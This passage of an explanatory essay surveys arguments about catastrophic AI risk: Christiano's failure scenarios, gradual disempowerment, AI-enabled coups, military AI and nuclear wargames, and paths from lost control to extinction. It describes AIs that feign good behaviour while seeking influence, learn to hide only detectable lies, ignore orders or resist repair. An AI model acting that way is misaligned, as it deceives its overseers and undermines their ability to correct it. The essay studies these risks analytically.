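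2. As AI runs more of society, the measured results improve while the real ones get worse, and the systems become too complex for people to correct.
3. Some AIs come to seek influence, and they behave well for as long as that helps them get it.
4. Society becomes so dependent on AI that it could not recover if many systems failed together.
5. A shock, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, starts a chain of failures.

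For example, an automated police force might learn to suppress complaints instead of preventing crime. The crime statistics would look good, and the people reading them might rely on other AIs to interpret them.

The first two premises could be enough for humanity to slowly lose control. Christiano expects the last three to cause a more sudden breakdown, but says this could also happen without violence. For example, generals might give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

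This argument depends on computers and extensive automation, but not on a new weapon. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, a small example of machines failing together. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Technicians repaired many of the computers by hand, and most services returned within days. Christiano worries about a future in which nobody could make such repairs and some of the failing systems would resist attempts at repair.

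*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) goes further, with an argument that doesn't require power-seeking AIs. It starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Workers earn wages, which they spend as consumers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have reason to educate people and listen to them. States that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and often give them less say.

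AI could weaken this dependence without anyone intending it. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to faster rivals, and governments would face similar pressure from other countries. Once AI did most of the work, taxes would come mainly from AI profits, and governments would have less reason to care what citizens wanted. Citizens would also find it harder to strike, protest or rebel, because automated surveillance and policing could stop them early.

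Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could not easily use one institution to repair another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the government for money, and the government would no longer need their taxes.

The full version of this argument, in which a state does not need its citizens at all, requires capable robots. Software can replace accountants and managers, but a country without robots would still need people to grow food, mend cables and fight. Those workers could go on strike, so they would keep some power, though less if an AI directed their work and could easily find replacements. A state could therefore largely ignore its citizens even without robots.

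Early signs could also be misleading. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, machines take over a growing share of tasks until none are left for people. Wages rise at first, because people become more productive at the remaining tasks, and then collapse before automation is complete. A government that waited for wages to fall might act too late.

### Coups with fewer accomplices

People could also use AI to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine this in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for Forethought. Would-be dictators have always needed help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. An AI that replaced soldiers might obey orders that they would refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

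The report identifies three dangers. Leaders could insist that the AIs working for a government or army be loyal to them personally. Someone could build secret loyalties into AIs that many institutions later adopt. Or a few people at an AI company or in a government could have sole access to systems much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

A coup of this kind doesn't require AIs with harmful aims of their own, since many people throughout history have wanted to seize power. The equipment it requires depends on the method. Seizing a capital by force without human soldiers would take large numbers of armed robots or drones. An elected leader who wanted to stay in office illegally might need only a cooperative police force and AI for surveillance, administration and propaganda. The second method is closer to existing technology, but more people could refuse to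 take part.

A successful coup would leave a person in charge, so it would not be an AI takeover. But a dictator with an automated police force and army could be very hard to remove, and might eventually lose control to the AIs that kept the regime in power.

### AI and war between states

Military AI could make war more likely even if every AI stayed loyal to its own side. Armies have a reason to let AI analyse intelligence, plan operations and control weapons, because the slower side might lose. But faster decisions leave leaders less time to check whether a warning is false. Automated systems on opposing sides could also react to each other in ways neither side expected. Trading programs contributed to something similar in May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Some of those trades were cancelled afterwards, which would be impossible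 with a missile strike.

AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack. If AI made it easier to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, a country might fear losing its weapons and decide to use them first. A government might do the same if it wrongly believed its rival could find all its submarines.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the 21 games. The result is a good reason not to let such models make launch decisions, but the models may have treated the exercise as fiction, and human players also take risks in games that they would avoid in real life. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over decisions to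 use nuclear weapons, but the agreement doesn't stop AI from supplying the warnings and advice people would use to make those decisions.

All the weapons in this argument already exist. Anyone making it has to show that AI would cause a war that would not have happened otherwise, which is difficult because AI could also prevent some wars by detecting false alarms or giving leaders better information.

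### From lost control to extinction

Most of these arguments stop short of human extinction. The table shows the outcome each one describes and what it would take to get from that outcome to extinction.

| Argument | Physical means | Where it ends | Further step to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Many possible, including peaceful ones | Permanent loss of power | AIs kill people or destroy what they live on |
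| Karnofsky | Data centres, human allies, weapons | People killed, enslaved or confined | AIs choose to kill, and reach every survivor |
| Christiano | Automated companies, police and armies | Lost control, perhaps with widespread destruction | AIs take or ruin what people need to live |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Computers, and robots for physical work | Lost influence, perhaps severe poverty | Machines take nearly all the land and energy |
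| AI-enabled coups | Loyal AIs in government and armed forces | Dictatorship | The ruler's AIs take over and do one of the above |
| Military AI | Existing weapons | War, perhaps nuclear | Something kills the survivors |

Christiano imagines a future in which people lose control but still spread through the stars, with human values as only one influence among many. On some views of the future, this would be a terrible loss even though humanity would not be extinct.

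Kulveit and colleagues describe the further step in the most detail. AIs might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until food and housing became unaffordable. Markets might also stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford to survive.

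Poverty could kill billions of people this way, but extinction would take much more. Ten thousand survivors who farmed half a hectare each would need 50 square kilometres, about a millionth of the world's agricultural land. To cause extinction, machines would have to take or spoil almost every habitable place, or someone would have to hunt down the survivors.

Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch's 2024 estimate of an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually gives up control in a way that leads to extinction, through pollution, exhausted resources or armed conflict. Critch expects this to involve automating enough industries to sustain an economy without people. If he is right, extinction would depend on self-sufficient industry, which nobody has built, though the earlier loss of control might not.

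### Unproven abilities and aims

These arguments still assume AIs that are more capable or more widely trusted than today's. A sceptic can fairly object to that, especially where the AIs are supposed to seek power. The objection is weaker against *Gradual Disempowerment*, which relies on competition between companies and between governments rather than on AIs seeking power. It is also weaker against the argument about coups, which relies on human ambition and applies even if AIs always do what their owners want.

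Karnofsky argues that we should worry about anything that could defeat all of humanity, even before we know whether it would try. This is a good reason to investigate an AI's aims, but we can't infer much from it about how likely a catastrophe is. A country's army could usually overthrow its government, for example, but most armies never try.

Tests and incidents provide some evidence about an AI's aims, but it is hard to interpret. Carlsmith points out that developers who penalise an AI for lying might teach it only to avoid the lies they can detect. Good behaviour would then be weak evidence of good aims, especially in an AI capable enough to know what its testers were looking for. This also makes the claim hard to refute, since a sceptic can't point to good behaviour as evidence against it. Reliable ways to examine an AI's goals directly would help settle the matter.

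### Would people notice and stop it?

A slow loss of control would give people years to react, unlike a sudden attack. Carlsmith expects that early failures could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. People have held back from some technologies before. Accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in several countries, and ethical objections have largely prevented human cloning.

But people can notice a problem and still fail to solve it. Carlsmith's example is climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and scientists began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem is still getting worse. Christiano adds that people might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because many of them would be getting richer. Any country that slowed down alone could fall behind its rivals.

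*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different doubt about gradual scenarios, which it says assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That is a strong assumption, because consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. Mass unemployment could leave AI companies short of customers, and angry voters could cut off the companies' money and electricity. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that AI systems could themselves control a growing share of spending. But the economy would first have to get through the transition, while people could still vote and strike.

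The Medicare breach supports both sides. The Australian government did not learn about it until September, about three months after it happened. OpenAI apologised within a week of the breach becoming public, and on 6 October its chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). People could correct the problem once they knew about it, but they found out late, and nobody yet depended on the system at fault.

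Dependence on AI is growing, but it is still shallow in most places. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 88% of organisations said they regularly used AI in at least one part of their business, but nearly two-thirds had not begun to extend it across the whole organisation. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that year he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. In December 2025, the US military launched an AI platform for about 3 million staff. Most of the people in these examples could still do their jobs without AI.

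People also still do most of the work. According to Kulveit and colleagues, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of the American economy for more than a century. They think intervention is still possible, and propose measuring AI's share of the economy and how many major corporate decisions it makes. If governments tracked those figures, they could act while companies and public services still had enough trained staff to take the work back.
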